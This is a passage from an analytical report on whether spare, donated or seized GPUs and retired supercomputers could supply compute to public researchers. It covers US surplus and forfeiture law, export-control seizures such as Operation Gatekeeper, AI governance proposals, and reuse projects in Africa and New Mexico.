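Even with all earlier quarters included, assuming the same rate of growth, the total is only about 8 per cent of what the industry now sells in three months. That share is probably too high, because Epoch AI's nine-month figure covers sales since 2024, and Epoch AI found faster growth in 2023.

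Repurposing therefore cannot keep public researchers close to the frontier, but it could give them much more computing power than they have now, since most of them work with a handful of GPUs. On quantity alone, premise 1 holds for ordinary academic research but not for frontier training. It is harder to show that the hardware is spare, because almost all of it has a buyer.

### Gifts of time and gifts of machines

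Some companies give compute away despite these prices. In August 2026 the Norwegian company Tydal Data Center gave a million GPU-hours to NTNU, the country's main technical university, and Simula, a research institute. Fossen (2026), in *Tydal gir én million GPU-timer til NTNU og Simula*, values the gift at 100 million kroner and reports that more will follow. A million GPU-hours is enough to run 114 GPUs for a year. The valuation works out to 100 kroner, or around ten dollars, per GPU-hour. That is about three times the November rental price of an H100, so either the chips are much newer or the valuation is high.

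Days earlier, Tydal had announced a contract worth 45 billion kroner, and the gift equals about 0.2 per cent of its value. The hours were surplus only if Tydal could not have sold them. The choice of recipient also raises a question about how such gifts are made, because Tydal's chair, Haakon Bryhni, is a professor at SimulaMet, a research centre that is part of Simula. That does not make the gift improper, but a researcher elsewhere in Norway with an equally good project had no such contact.

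In July 2026, NVIDIA donated a new DGX GB300, a single rack with 72 of its latest GPUs, to the Naval Postgraduate School in California for teaching and research. *Nvidia donates a DGX GB300 to the US military’s top science school* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the gift went through the school's foundation, which avoided the competitive bidding of a military purchase. One estimate valued the system at $15 million, but neither side confirmed this. HardverFokusz.hu gives $6.5 million as a high price for a comparable rack, so the estimate may include the storage and cooling that other companies supplied.

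The machine was never surplus, because NVIDIA could have sold it to any of its customers. The donation reflects the manufacturer's generosity or its marketing, not a stock of hardware that nobody needs, so it doesn't support premise 1. But the school doesn't have to keep asking for more time, as it would with a grant of computing hours. Running constantly, the rack's 72 GPUs supply about 630,000 GPU-hours a year for as long as it works.

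### How the US government disposes of surplus equipment

Governments cannot usually rent out old machines for profit, so opportunity cost matters less to them, and public hardware is more likely to be truly spare. American law separates two terms that everyday speech treats as one. Property is "excess" when the agency holding it no longer needs it, and "surplus" when no other federal agency needs it either. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property, makes the second decision. Under the rules in force in 2025, equipment normally goes through these steps:

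1. The agency looks for another use within its own offices and laboratories.
2. If it finds none, it reports the equipment to the GSA as excess. Other federal agencies can then claim it, usually without paying for the equipment itself.
3. If no agency wants it, the equipment becomes surplus and the GSA can allocate it to state agencies. These donate it to public bodies and to eligible non-profit organisations, including universities. Recipients often pay a handling fee, and must put the equipment to use within a year and keep using it for a year.
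4. The GSA or the agency sells what remains, generally by public auction. The money normally goes to the Treasury and not to the laboratory that used the machine.

Forfeited goods come to the government by another route and have rules of their own.

Excess federal research equipment can bypass most of the usual disposal process. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710(i), the head of an agency or the director of a federal laboratory may lend, lease or give it directly to an educational institution or non-profit organisation. The recipient must use it for technical and scientific education or research, and a gift transfers ownership. Transfers are at the official's discretion, so a university can request equipment but has no right to receive it.

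Executive Order 12999, which President Clinton signed in 1996, is stronger but narrower. It directs agencies to give schools and non-profit organisations the highest preference when they donate educationally useful computers. The order defines that equipment by its suitability for teaching from pre-kindergarten to the end of secondary school. This definition easily covers laptops but not a water-cooled supercomputer, so the direct gift under section 3710(i) matters more for large machines.

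Stanford University has obtained two federal supercomputers by submitting proposals. Stanford HPC Center's *Donations* records that the Department of Defense awarded it Shepard, a system valued at $10.2 million, in August 2018, three months after the application. In December 2019, the National Science Foundation awarded it part of Yellowstone, which the National Center for Atmospheric Research had retired in Wyoming two years earlier. Stanford valued that part, which included 1,080 servers, at $5 million. Both awards look like direct gifts of research equipment, although Stanford's account doesn't name the legal authority for them.

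Steve Jones, who runs the Stanford centre, had only been looking for free network switches. NCAR reports that transferring ownership and moving the equipment took about a year and much work by its own staff. Stanford now runs 320 of the servers as one system and 380 in other clusters. Another 128 are in teaching clusters, and students learn to assemble machines from the broken ones. The reuse was a modest success, since the servers contain ordinary processors and Stanford already had a computing centre to put them in.

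### Why Cheyenne went to auction

Yellowstone's successor, Cheyenne, cost about $30 million and entered service in January 2017 as the world's twentieth-fastest supercomputer. NCAR meant to replace it after five years, but the pandemic delayed parts for the next machine, so about 20 engineers kept it running for two more. It served more than 4,400 users over its life, according to NCAR's *HPE SGI ICE XA*. In 2023, before retiring Cheyenne, NCAR invited any organisation interested in the hardware to get in touch.

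Cheyenne shut down on the last day of that year, and by the spring of 2024 the GSA was auctioning it online with an opening price of $2,500, ITC.ua reported. According to the listing, faulty connectors in the cooling system were spraying water, and about one per cent of the servers had failed in the previous six months, mostly because of memory errors. Data Center Dynamics noted that the seller would repair neither problem and that much of the equipment was custom-made. The buyer would have to hire professional movers for the machine, which weighed about 47 tons. The sale did not include the cabling or the storage system.

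Bids for the Cheyenne supercomputer stood at $15,740 with three days to go. Twenty-seven bidders took part, and the auction closed at $480,085, according to Tom's Hardware's *Multi-million dollar Cheyenne supercomputer auction ends with $480,085 bid*. That was about 1.6 per cent of the machine's original cost. The buyer remained anonymous, but an NCAR employee told Jean (2024), in *47-Ton Cheyenne Supercomputer Sold To Mystery Buyer For $480,000*, that it was probably one of the centre's university partners. Others expected the buyer to break the machine up. ServeTheHome's *Leaky HPE SGI Cheyenne Supercomputer for Sale at Perhaps a Deal* valued the processors and memory at close to $700,000, before fees and the fall in prices that selling thousands of identical parts would cause.

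The law allowed Cheyenne to be donated, and the same laboratory had arranged a donation with Yellowstone. heise online's *Well-used supercomputer auctioned off for 480,000 US dollars* reports that the operators gave the constantly leaking cooling system as one reason for selling, but the leak does not explain why they sold the machine instead of giving it away. If the GSA followed the usual order, federal agencies and the state donation programmes had already passed it up. The most likely explanation is that Cheyenne was too expensive to house and run, even as a gift. It needed a building with water cooling and up to 1.7 megawatts, and at ordinary American prices a year's electricity would have cost more than the winning bid. Its successor, Derecho, does about three and a half times as much work on similar power. According to heise online, Cheyenne would probably never run again.

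The short schedule may also have made a donation less likely. The auction ended about four months after Cheyenne was shut down, whereas Stanford received its award two years after Yellowstone's retirement. A university that first heard of Cheyenne from the auction site had only a few days to find a megawatt of power. Cheyenne could also have been divided, since Stanford took only the parts of Yellowstone it could use. If an agency advertised a machine a year before retiring it and let several universities divide it, more of the hardware might stay in research.

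For premise 1, Cheyenne is evidence that government surplus exists but can be nearly worthless by the time it becomes available. Cheyenne had no GPUs. Derecho has 328 A100s, so its retirement will release less than 4 per cent of the number in the eBay listing.

### Ways to obtain private surplus

Since most AI hardware is in private hands, advocates need some way to get companies to share it. Voluntary gifts are the simplest because they need no new law, and the company can give whatever costs it least, such as idle hours at night. But the company also chooses who benefits and when, as Tydal did, and it can stop when demand rises. Gifts are likely to be largest when the market is weak and smallest when rents are high and researchers can least afford them.

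Tax relief could make giving more attractive, but existing American rules do little for old servers. A company that donates equipment can usually deduct its market value minus any profit that would have been taxed as ordinary income if the company had sold it. If the equipment has been fully written off, its whole market value normally counts as such profit, so the deduction is zero. Companies can write off most equipment bought since January 2025 in full in the first year. A more generous deduction for scientific equipment applies only if the donor made it and the recipient is its first user, so it might suit a chip manufacturer but excludes the owner of a retired cluster.

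Suppose a company has fully written-off servers that would sell for $1 million. It would keep $790,000 from the sale after federal corporate tax at 21 per cent, but nothing if it donated them. If a new rule let it deduct the full $1 million for a donation, it would save $210,000 in tax, still $580,000 less than it would keep by selling. That deduction would therefore mainly reward companies that had already decided to donate. It would also tempt them to overvalue the hardware, which would be hard to detect without reliable sale prices.

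A government can instead ask for compute in return for money it is already spending. Wyoming helped pay for the centre that housed Cheyenne, and its state university has been entitled to 20 per cent of the centre's computing capacity since 2012. The university still had that share of Derecho in February 2026, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Future Of Wyoming’s Derecho Supercomputer Uncertain Amid Management Change* (2026). Because the share was written into an agreement, it has survived two changes of machine, which a one-off gift could not have done.

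Applying this to commercial sites would be a bigger step. By 2025 more than thirty American states exempted data-centre equipment from sales tax, and a state could grant the exemption only to companies that give a share of their running time to public use. One per cent of a site like Colossus 2, roughly the capacity of Alps, would supply 96 million GPU-hours a year, worth $300 million at November's rental price. A company asked to give up that much might build in another state or demand a larger exemption to offset the loss. With a larger exemption, taxpayers would be paying full price for the computing time without the state acknowledging it.

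A condition that covers only idle, interruptible hours would cost the company far less and comes closer to asking for spare capacity. Those hours would suit small experiments and batches of model tests better than classes with fixed schedules. But the operator decides which hours count as idle. Customers had reserved most new capacity in 2026, and an operator whose whole site is reserved could honour the agreement while providing almost no computing time. The state would therefore need a guaranteed minimum and have to pay for it.

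## Seizure: how a state comes to hold hardware and what it may do with it

Governments can also take hardware from unwilling owners. For example, customs officers can stop a shipment, or a court can order a smuggler to give up the goods. In these cases, Premise 2, that someone may lawfully hand the hardware over, depends on whether the government owns the machines or is only holding them.

### Custody and ownership

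| Procedure | What the state does | Who owns the hardware afterwards | What the owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detention | Holds goods, usually at a border, while officials check whether the shipment is legal | The same owner | Nothing |
| Seizure | Takes custody because it suspects an offence | The same owner, unless forfeiture follows | Nothing |
| Forfeiture | Takes ownership because of an offence or breach | The state | Nothing |
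| Compulsory purchase | Buys property whether or not the owner wants to sell | The state | Market value |
| Requisition | Takes property, or the use of it, in an emergency | The state, or the same owner if the state only borrows it | Compensation, often settled later |
| Surrender under a treaty | Gives up or destroys what it promised to | Whoever the treaty names | Whatever the treaty provides |

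Detention can end in release, as it did for some imported bitcoin miners, computers built only for the calculations that earn new bitcoin. Reuters reported, in a story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, that as many as 10,000 of these machines had been stuck at American ports at one point. Officials had raised concerns about radio emissions, which the industry called groundless, but they later began releasing the machines. One broker said thousands had been released, while an executive at another firm said most were still held. The government never owned the machines it released, so it could not have given them to a university. They would also have been useless for AI, because their chips perform only one kind of calculation.

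### What export controls cover

Most known seizures of AI chips enforce export controls, which limit what goods may leave a country and where they may go. Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful chips. The *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, reports that officials refuse licences for China by default, with some exceptions.

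The American rules rank chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. A sworn statement by a Commerce Department agent, Fox (2025), in *Criminal Complaint*, gives the thresholds. The controls apply to data-centre chips that score at least 4,800, and to those that score at least 1,600 and also pack enough performance into their area. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

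312 × 16 = 4,992

That puts the A100 just over the line. An H100 scores about three times as much.

These rules restrict where a chip goes, not who may own one inside the United States. An H200 on its way to Shenzhen without a licence is contraband, but officials who seize it do not need to destroy it as they would drugs, because an American university could legally run it.

Export rules can also change before a court case ends. In December 2025 President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell H200s to China. On the same day, prosecutors revealed a smuggling case in which many of the chips were H200s, according to The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business. A later rule change does not by itself excuse an earlier violation, but it weakens the security argument for keeping those chips off the market.

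### Operation Gatekeeper

Investigators called that case Operation Gatekeeper. A Texan businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, bought NVIDIA hardware from the computer maker Lenovo and lied about who would use it. In May 2025 agents found workers in a New Jersey warehouse covering NVIDIA's labels with those of an apparently invented brand, "SANDKYAN". The agents quietly removed the hardware. The smugglers thought an undercover agent had stolen it and paid a $1 million ransom into a government-controlled bank account. When three lorries arrived to collect the hardware on 28 May, the Commerce Department formally detained it.

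A company registered in Colorado had already sent the warehouse's owner a legal demand claiming that it owned the goods, and a man who said he was its lawyer waited outside during the operation. The department sent him a detention notice on 3 June. Fox alleges that the smugglers then worked on a false story to get the hardware back.

Fox values the detained goods at about $30.3 million. They included 91 boards with eight H200s each, 20 boards with eight A100s each, 31 servers, 14 boxes of H200s and 23 boards that agents could not identify because someone had altered the labels. If the servers and unidentified boards also held eight GPUs each, there were around 1,400 GPUs in total, somewhat more than in the Kempner Institute's cluster at Harvard. The H200s on the 91 boards alone could supply 6.4 million GPU-hours a year, about as many as training Apertus took.

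The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* gives a larger total for the whole operation, more than $50 million. Its headline describes the total as GPUs, but the text includes cash as well as NVIDIA technology, so the hardware was worth less than the headline suggests. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. Two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty and were awaiting trial in early 2026.

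### From a guilty plea to clear title

A guilty plea does not give the government full ownership straight away. The Export Control Reform Act makes a convicted person forfeit the goods that they illegally exported or meant to export. For Gatekeeper's hardware to become government property by this route, the case has to pass through the steps in 21 U.S.C. 853:

1. The judge issues a preliminary order, which deals only with the defendant's interest in the goods.
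2. Prosecutors notify anyone else who might have a claim. Those people have 30 days to file a petition.
3. The judge decides the petitions. A claimant wins by showing that their right to the goods was better than the defendant's when the crime took place, or that they bought the goods honestly and with no reason for suspicion.
4. The government receives clear title to whatever is left, and can pass that title on.

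If nobody files a claim in time, the government takes the property when the court enters its final order, according to the law-firm guide *Ancillary Claims in Criminal Forfeiture Proceedings*. If someone does, the dispute can be long. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2025) heard the case of a fraudster who bought land with stolen pandemic relief money and then used the land as security for another loan. Two outside parties petitioned for a share after the preliminary order, and the trial court granted one of the petitions. Lenders to an AI company could make similar claims on its chips.

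Prosecutors don't always need a conviction to take property, because in civil forfeiture they sue the property itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Crime and Forfeiture* notes that the owner's innocence is irrelevant unless a statute says otherwise. In 2000, Congress gave innocent owners a defence in most federal cases, but it exempted customs law and a major statute on illegal exports. The Department of Justice has used civil forfeiture against equipment that it linked to sales of military technology to China.

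In one export-control case, the government put forfeited property to public use, though the property was money rather than hardware. A network tried to send a jig grinder, a very precise machine tool, from a Connecticut manufacturer to Russia. A company involved pleaded guilty in December 2022, and in March 2023 a judge ordered the forfeiture of $484,696 that had gone to the manufacturer, according to the Department of Justice. In February 2024 the department announced that it was transferring the money to Estonia for aid to Ukraine. The government can therefore direct forfeited property to a public purpose it chooses when it has the legal authority.

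### Sale, official use, transfer or destruction

Valuable forfeited goods are normally sold. Section 853 directs the Attorney General to dispose of forfeited property "by sale or any other commercially feasible means", while protecting innocent people's rights. The U.S. Marshals Service's *Asset Forfeiture* describes the service's job as managing and selling what the Justice Department seizes and forfeits. The proceeds generally go into a fund that pays for investigations and the forfeiture programme.

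Official use means the government keeps the property. Under 18 U.S.C. 981(e), which covers civil forfeiture, the Attorney General may retain it or transfer it to another federal agency or to a state or local police force that took part in the case. Justice Department policy bars its staff from using seized property before the forfeiture is final, unless a court allows it.

Universities are not on that list of recipients, but they could apparently gain access to forfeited GPUs indirectly. The Attorney General could transfer the GPUs to the Department of Energy for one of its national laboratories, which could give outside researchers time on them. If the laboratory later had no use for the machines, it could donate them to a university as excess research equipment under section 3710(i). Premise 2 can therefore hold for forfeited chips, but only if a federal agency wants them first.

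Officials can also destroy forfeited goods that are dangerous, illegal to own or worthless. In 2021 police in the Malaysian state of Sarawak crushed 1,069 bitcoin miners with a steamroller after a case about stolen electricity. A working H200 does not meet any of those three conditions for destruction.

### How many chips governments have seized

Apart from Gatekeeper, the seizures are small. A Florida indictment of November 2025 accuses four people of using a fake property company to buy GPUs for China. Two shipments, with 400 A100s, got through. Officials stopped ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s, but the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) says that the government will seek forfeiture only of the H200s. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the government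 was still seeking them. Fifty H200s running all year would supply 438,000 GPU-hours, enough for 43 awards of 10,000 GPU-hours, the size of the imaginary college's award.

Malaysia has required permits since 2025 for exporting or forwarding advanced American AI chips. In June 2026, its customs officers seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit at Kuala Lumpur's airport (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October they intercepted another 30, worth about 50 million ringgit ($12.2 million). The October servers were worth more than twice as much each, so they probably held newer chips. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that officials link both shipments to one smuggling syndicate and were still investigating.

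Other cases involve much larger sums, but mostly for hardware that prosecutors say has already left the country, so researchers can't use it. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), for example, concerns servers that the accused allegedly sent to China.

Assuming each Malaysian server held eight GPUs, the two airport seizures, Gatekeeper's warehouse and the Florida H200s total roughly 2,300 GPUs. The A100 cluster on eBay had four times as many. Premise 1 therefore holds for seized chips only on the scale of a department or a single university. The supply is also unpredictable, because it depends on which smugglers officials happen to catch.

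As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of seized AI chips reaching researchers anywhere, so nobody has tested the route through a national laboratory with a real set of GPUs. This doesn't prove that governments have refused to donate the chips, because the known cases are recent and many are unfinished.

### What a long case costs

Suppose that hardware loses 30 per cent of its value each year. After three years in a government warehouse, the share left is:

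(1 − 0.30)³ = 0.343

Gatekeeper's $30.3 million of equipment would then be worth about $10.4 million. Even three years may be optimistic. In a case about exports to Russia, reproduced on FindLaw, officials seized $299,218 in October 2017 and filed for forfeiture almost five years later. The money was held in a Treasury account, but a GPU held that long would keep only about 17 per cent of its value at the same rate of depreciation.

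Other cases move faster. In a civil case over seven night-vision devices, a federal judge gave reasons for a ruling ten months after the government filed its complaint (Cooper, 2018, *Memorandum Opinion*).

The 30 per cent is an assumption, and used GPU prices in 2026 were holding up much better than that. But even a chip that keeps its price falls further behind new ones while it waits.

Courts can reduce the loss by ordering an early sale. Federal rules allow a sale before the case ends if the property is deteriorating or costs too much to keep. The proceeds then take the place of the property, and an owner who wins the case receives them. Researchers would benefit only if a university bought the chips or the government later spent the proceeds on computing. Lending the GPUs to a laboratory during the case would put them to use sooner, but the government might then have to return worn machines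 to an owner who had done nothing wrong.

### Italy's confiscated villas and companies

Italy has much more experience of giving confiscated property a public use. Law 109 of 1996, which followed a petition with about a million signatures, allows the state to give local councils buildings and land taken from the mafia. A council can use a building itself or lend it free of charge to a charity or cooperative. Villas have become schools, shelters and youth centres, and cooperatives grow food on confiscated farms.

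More than 1,000 organisations were running such properties by 2024, according to Libera, the anti-mafia network that organised the petition. The economists Tito Boeri, Marco Di Cataldo and Elisabetta Pietrostefani found that house prices rose near buildings that had gone back into use, and that the effect faded with distance. This suggests the neighbourhood benefits, although prices don't measure how well each project is run. Many other properties have stood empty for years because of legal disputes, damage or councils that lacked money for repairs.

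Confiscated companies have done much worse, and most have ended in liquidation. Banks withdraw credit, customers leave, and a business that relied on intimidation or unpaid taxes may not survive without them. A GPU cluster is more like a company than a villa, because it needs skilled staff and a lot of electricity from the first day and can't sit idle for ten years and still be useful.

The European Union's 2024 asset-recovery directive includes a weaker form of social reuse. It provides for confiscated property to serve public or social purposes "where appropriate", but lets each country decide when that is. Its rules on early sale may matter more for chips, because they cover frozen property that is losing value quickly or needs expertise that is hard to find, and GPUs can meet both descriptions. Member states had until 23 November 2026 to write the directive into national law.

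### Taking a whole data centre

No government has seized a frontier-scale data centre over a violation of an AI law. The United States has no federal licence for frontier training that it could revoke, and California's 2025 law on frontier models relies on fines. Still, some published proposals would give governments much more control over large clusters.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. People could keep using existing AI services.

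The draft mainly covers where chips are and what they run. Moving a cluster to a monitored site does not by itself change who owns it, so a public research programme would still need either the owner's consent, a purchase, or forfeiture under national law. The limit on training would also apply to the new users. Universities could study existing models on the monitored clusters, but they could not train another model like Apertus, which took about six times the proposed maximum.

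Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, proposes that the government buy GPUs instead. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on strategic supplies, lets the president buy goods needed for national defence and put government orders ahead of other customers'. Dodge argues that GPUs qualify, and would use them to build a public cloud that could eventually serve researchers outside government.

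The government would own these GPUs from the start, so it would not need to seize them. But purchases above $50 million need approval from Congress unless the president declares an emergency or a severe shortfall. Dodge also acknowledges that buying scarce chips could displace other important users. Congress put only $588 million into the act's fund for 2024, which would have bought at most 19,600 H100s at $30,000 each, with nothing left for servers or buildings. Many of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

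The act once also allowed outright requisition, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to requisition a data centre today would need a clear statute.

### The case for reusing a seized data centre

Advocates of reuse have to defend four claims: that the state owns the site lawfully, that researchers would gain more from the machines than from the money from selling them, that nobody seized the site to get the machines, and that running it again would not defeat the purpose of seizing it.

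It is hard for a state to take ownership of hardware at this scale. A court might find that forfeiture of a site like the $35.8 billion Colossus 2 was disproportionate to a breach of licence. In 1998 the US Supreme Court blocked the forfeiture of $357,144 from a traveller whose only offence was failing to declare it. The site's customers and lenders may also have done nothing wrong. A state can use compulsory purchase without proving an offence, but the US Constitution requires fair compensation. Colossus 2 would cost almost 48 times the $750 million that the Defense Production Act fund may normally hold. A government with that much to spend could instead order newer chips and choose its own site.

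Selling the machines and funding research with the proceeds is a serious alternative for smuggled GPUs, because the offence concerned their destination and they can legally be sold to any law-abiding American buyer. Selling suits a data centre less well, because the most likely buyer of a million GPUs is another AI company, which could return the same capacity to frontier training within months. If the state seized the site to reduce that capacity, it has more reason to keep the machines, or even destroy them, than to sell them.

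The suspicion that agencies seize property for profit has some basis in the United States, where forfeited money helps fund the agencies that pursue it. State and local police can receive up to 80 per cent of the proceeds in some federal cases. Universities that relied on seized GPUs would have a similar interest in more seizures. Italy reduces this problem by giving confiscated villas to councils and charities rather than to the police who investigated the owners. An AI law could name the recipients in advance and let the enforcement agency recover only its costs.

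The last claim depends on why the state acted. Letting a laboratory in Tennessee use GPUs that were seized on their way to China does not defeat an export rule. But if a regulator closes a cluster because it is too dangerous to leave running, and then reopens it under a university's name, the cluster can still carry out a forbidden training run. Someone would have to check what every user ran, and a thief or a careless administrator could defeat those checks.

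Nuclear disarmament is a partial precedent. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, which made it unfit for bombs, and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations. The nearest equivalent for a cluster is to remove the interconnect and spread the GPUs among many universities, which would prevent frontier training but still allow small experiments.

Dispersal is easier to reverse than dilution, though, because a buyer can collect GPUs and link them again. It would also conflict with MIRI's approach, because inspectors can watch one large site far more easily than many small ones. Colossus 2 alone could be split into 68,750 sets of 16 H100-equivalents, each just small enough to escape the draft's rule on declared facilities. A government following the draft would do better to keep the machines together under guard and let researchers use them remotely.

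## Usability: what it takes to make transferred hardware work

Premise 3 is that a public body can run spare or seized machines for less than the alternatives cost. To be usable, the machines need enough power, cooling, network capacity and storage, software that still supports them, staff who can run them, and users with work for them. The best evidence on how to meet these needs comes from supercomputers built from ordinary processors, because universities have been reusing those for more than a decade.

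### The HPC Ecosystems Project

The HPC (high-performance computing) Ecosystems Project redeploys retired supercomputers to African universities and research institutes. South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing (CHPC) runs the project, and its staff describe the first decade frankly in Johnston, Timm and colleagues' *Ten years of the HPC Ecosystems Project*.

The project began with Ranger, a supercomputer that the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) switched on in 2008 and retired in 2013. TACC split it up and sent 40 racks to Africa: 16 to Tanzania, 4 to Botswana and 20 to the CHPC, which planned to pass them on. *NSF Petaflopper Skips Retirement for New Life in Africa* (Trader, 2014) explains that this was possible because each rack could work as a machine on its own. The immediate purpose was to prepare African countries for the Square Kilometre Array, a giant radio telescope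 whose data would need skilled people across the continent.

| Phase | Systems added | Main source of hardware | What the project changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | 5 | Ranger | Offered a week of training and checked each site's space, power and cooling |
| 2016–2018 | 10 | Ranger, Cambridge University, the CHPC | Assessed sites before delivery and bought each new recipient a server for storage and management |
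| 2018–2020 | 5 | Stampede, Ranger's successor in Texas | Held competitive bids and adopted widely supported software |
| 2020–2023 | 15 | Stampede, the CHPC | Sent smaller systems with software already installed and moved training online |

By the end of 2023 the project had deployed 35 systems in 11 countries and trained more than 700 people. But late in the second phase, only 6 of the 15 sites that had received hardware were operational.

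### Why nine of the fifteen sites stalled

Software was one cause of the failures. The CHPC wrote its own package for managing the clusters, but only three of the nine sites that used it had a working system. Three of the five sites that put together their own software succeeded, and one site never installed any. These numbers are too small to prove much, and the sites able to build their own software probably had better staff. But the CHPC's package lacked a driver for Ranger's network hardware, and few people outside the project used it, so technicians had almost nobody to ask for help. The University of Namibia found that OpenHPC, a free package with an active community, supported the hardware, and the project later adopted it.

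The first recipients also lacked storage and a server to manage the cluster, both of which the racks needed to run. Import delays held up other recipients for months or even years. Once a machine arrived, it often sat unused until somebody learned to install it.

Technicians needed more than the short course that Johnston and colleagues had assumed would prepare them to run a cluster and keep learning by themselves. Many had little experience of Linux, the operating system that nearly all clusters use, and staff at some sites didn't want to reveal gaps in their knowledge on the project's public forum. In the third phase, better training made technicians attractive to other employers, and some sites lost them and needed the CHPC to come back and start again.

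Some of the problems were organizational rather than technical. Managers gave the machines low priority or only a short-term budget, access rules kept out other departments, and researchers who might have used a cluster didn't know their university had one. Johnston and colleagues think some institutions applied mainly because others were applying.

### Readiness checks and bids

The project's first check of a site covered the machine room, its power and cooling, and whether staff could get a full rack inside. From the second phase, an institution had to complete a readiness evaluation and the project team had to assess the site before the CHPC would allocate any hardware. The evaluation still covered only technical matters, so sites passed it and then stalled over budgets or access rules. The CHPC added questions about both to the form.

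In the third phase, more institutions wanted hardware than the CHPC could supply, so it held a competition. Each applicant submitted a detailed proposal, accepted conditions on how it would use the machine, stated its operating budget, described its technicians' skills, and named the people responsible for networking, security and the building. Established institutions with more resources tended to win. Many of the remaining applicants were smaller, so in the fourth phase the CHPC typically sent them half a rack of Stampede, or 20 nodes. Each had to nominate a pilot user, a researcher with some technical experience who would test the system alongside the technicians.

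Johnston and colleagues report better results where a site forms a steering committee of a senior manager, technical staff and a pilot user. They also recommend at least two technicians per site, so that the machine can keep running if one resigns. These changes address the failures of the early years, but they give no later count to compare with 6 out of 15. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the number of systems is a poor measure of the science done on them, and that they have no reasonable recourse against a site that lets its cluster sit idle.

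They also warn that a growing supply of retired machines could result in "shifting e-waste disposal to Africa". The donor saves the cost of scrapping its old supercomputer, but the recipient will eventually have to scrap it, perhaps without ever having managed to turn it on. A transfer agreement could address this by making the donor pay for disposal in advance.

### What one rack did in Namibia

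The University of Namibia, one of the successes, has run a Ranger rack since 2017. Shapopi, Limbo and Backes found in *Namibia's first high performance computer* (2023) that the rack's nodes still worked as efficiently as when Ranger was new. The university powered only 24 of the 48 nodes and kept the rest as spares. Students used the rack for two master's theses and a bachelor's thesis, and the national weather service used it to simulate a storm whose floods had killed livestock.

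The rack had very little computing power. With every node running, it would perform about 4 trillion operations a second in the standard test for supercomputers. A single A100 has a peak of 9.7 trillion at the same numerical precision and probably uses about a fiftieth of the electricity. The network was also slow. Data from a cluster in Johannesburg typically arrived at 1.6 megabytes a second, so Apertus's 63 terabytes of training text would take 15 months to download. The case for sending Ranger to Namibia therefore rests on the training and projects that resulted, not on cheap computing.

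### Deployments in 2026

Johnston (2026), in *HPC Ecosystems Project*, counts 36 sites up to 2025, only one more than at the end of 2023. The project then delivered several systems in early 2026. The CHPC assembled and tested a Stampede cluster at its own centre before transporting it to the University of Mpumalanga. HPC Ecosystems Project's *The successful delivery and commissioning of the Stampede 1 OpenHPC Cluster* describes a plan for six months of support and testing by pilot users before the official launch. Cape Peninsula University of Technology also received a Stampede cluster, according to HPC Ecosystems Project's *Big News for CPUT* (2026).

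In February, students at the University of the Witwatersrand received 34 components, mostly server models from around 2008. The servers contain ordinary processors, so they suit practice much better than serious AI work, although CSIR's *Retired supercomputers power Africa's problem-solver pipeline* says they will be used for AI. The students can use them in their club, which trains undergraduates and prepares for international supercomputing contests. The club has published two papers on how it uses donated machines.

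Very old hardware can take a lot of work to revive. At Sol Plaatje University, the Ranger racks were dormant until a team rebuilt the network drivers, changed how the nodes start up and configured each one by hand. The HPC Ecosystems Project (2026) reported in July that 41 of 48 nodes were online. In one test, the 41 nodes estimated pi from random numbers 40 times as fast as one node. That calculation needs almost no communication between nodes, so the result doesn't suggest that the cluster could train a model efficiently.

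The project is still short of money and staff. In May 2026 some hardware from Stampede2, a later and more efficient machine, was still in Texas because the project needed money to ship a container. Johnston, who led the project for years, has since moved to IDIA, a South African institute for data-intensive astronomy.

### Whole clusters for experiments in New Mexico

PRObE, a computing centre in Los Alamos, New Mexico, reused machines for research that new supercomputers could not easily support. It opened in 2012 with $10 million from the National Science Foundation and 2,048 retired computers from Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Los Alamos PRObE Center Allows Computer Scientists to Test Super-Computing*.

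PRObE's users were systems researchers, who design the software that lets many computers work together. They want to replace everything on a cluster and make parts of it fail on purpose. Garth Gibson, one of PRObE's founders, pointed out in Carnegie Mellon University's *One-of-a-Kind Center Opens* that other scientists need a new supercomputer immediately, so nobody will let a systems researcher break it. Other scientists aren't waiting to use a retired supercomputer.

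PRObE's largest cluster, Kodiak, had 1,024 computers, and one project could have all of them for days or weeks. Gibson, Grider and colleagues (2013) report in *PRObE* that, in an early experiment, the designers of a storage system called Eiger tested it on up to 384 machines at once, with as many as 128 in each simulated data centre. They had been able to test its predecessor on only 16. The machines were old and slow, but their number mattered more than their speed for this experiment.

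Reviving a cluster for PRObE took two to three months. Los Alamos never released drives or other storage, for security reasons, so staff had to fit new ones. At five minutes per computer, fitting drives in a cluster of 4,000 would take 333 hours. In *Repurposing Supercomputers*, Jacobson, who managed PRObE, put the cost of a megawatt of electricity at about $1 million a year. The foundation paid for the electricity, so researchers could use the machines free of charge. Los Alamos usually sent about 20 per cent extra hardware as spares. PRObE kept labour costs down by employing nearly 40 high-school students over six years.

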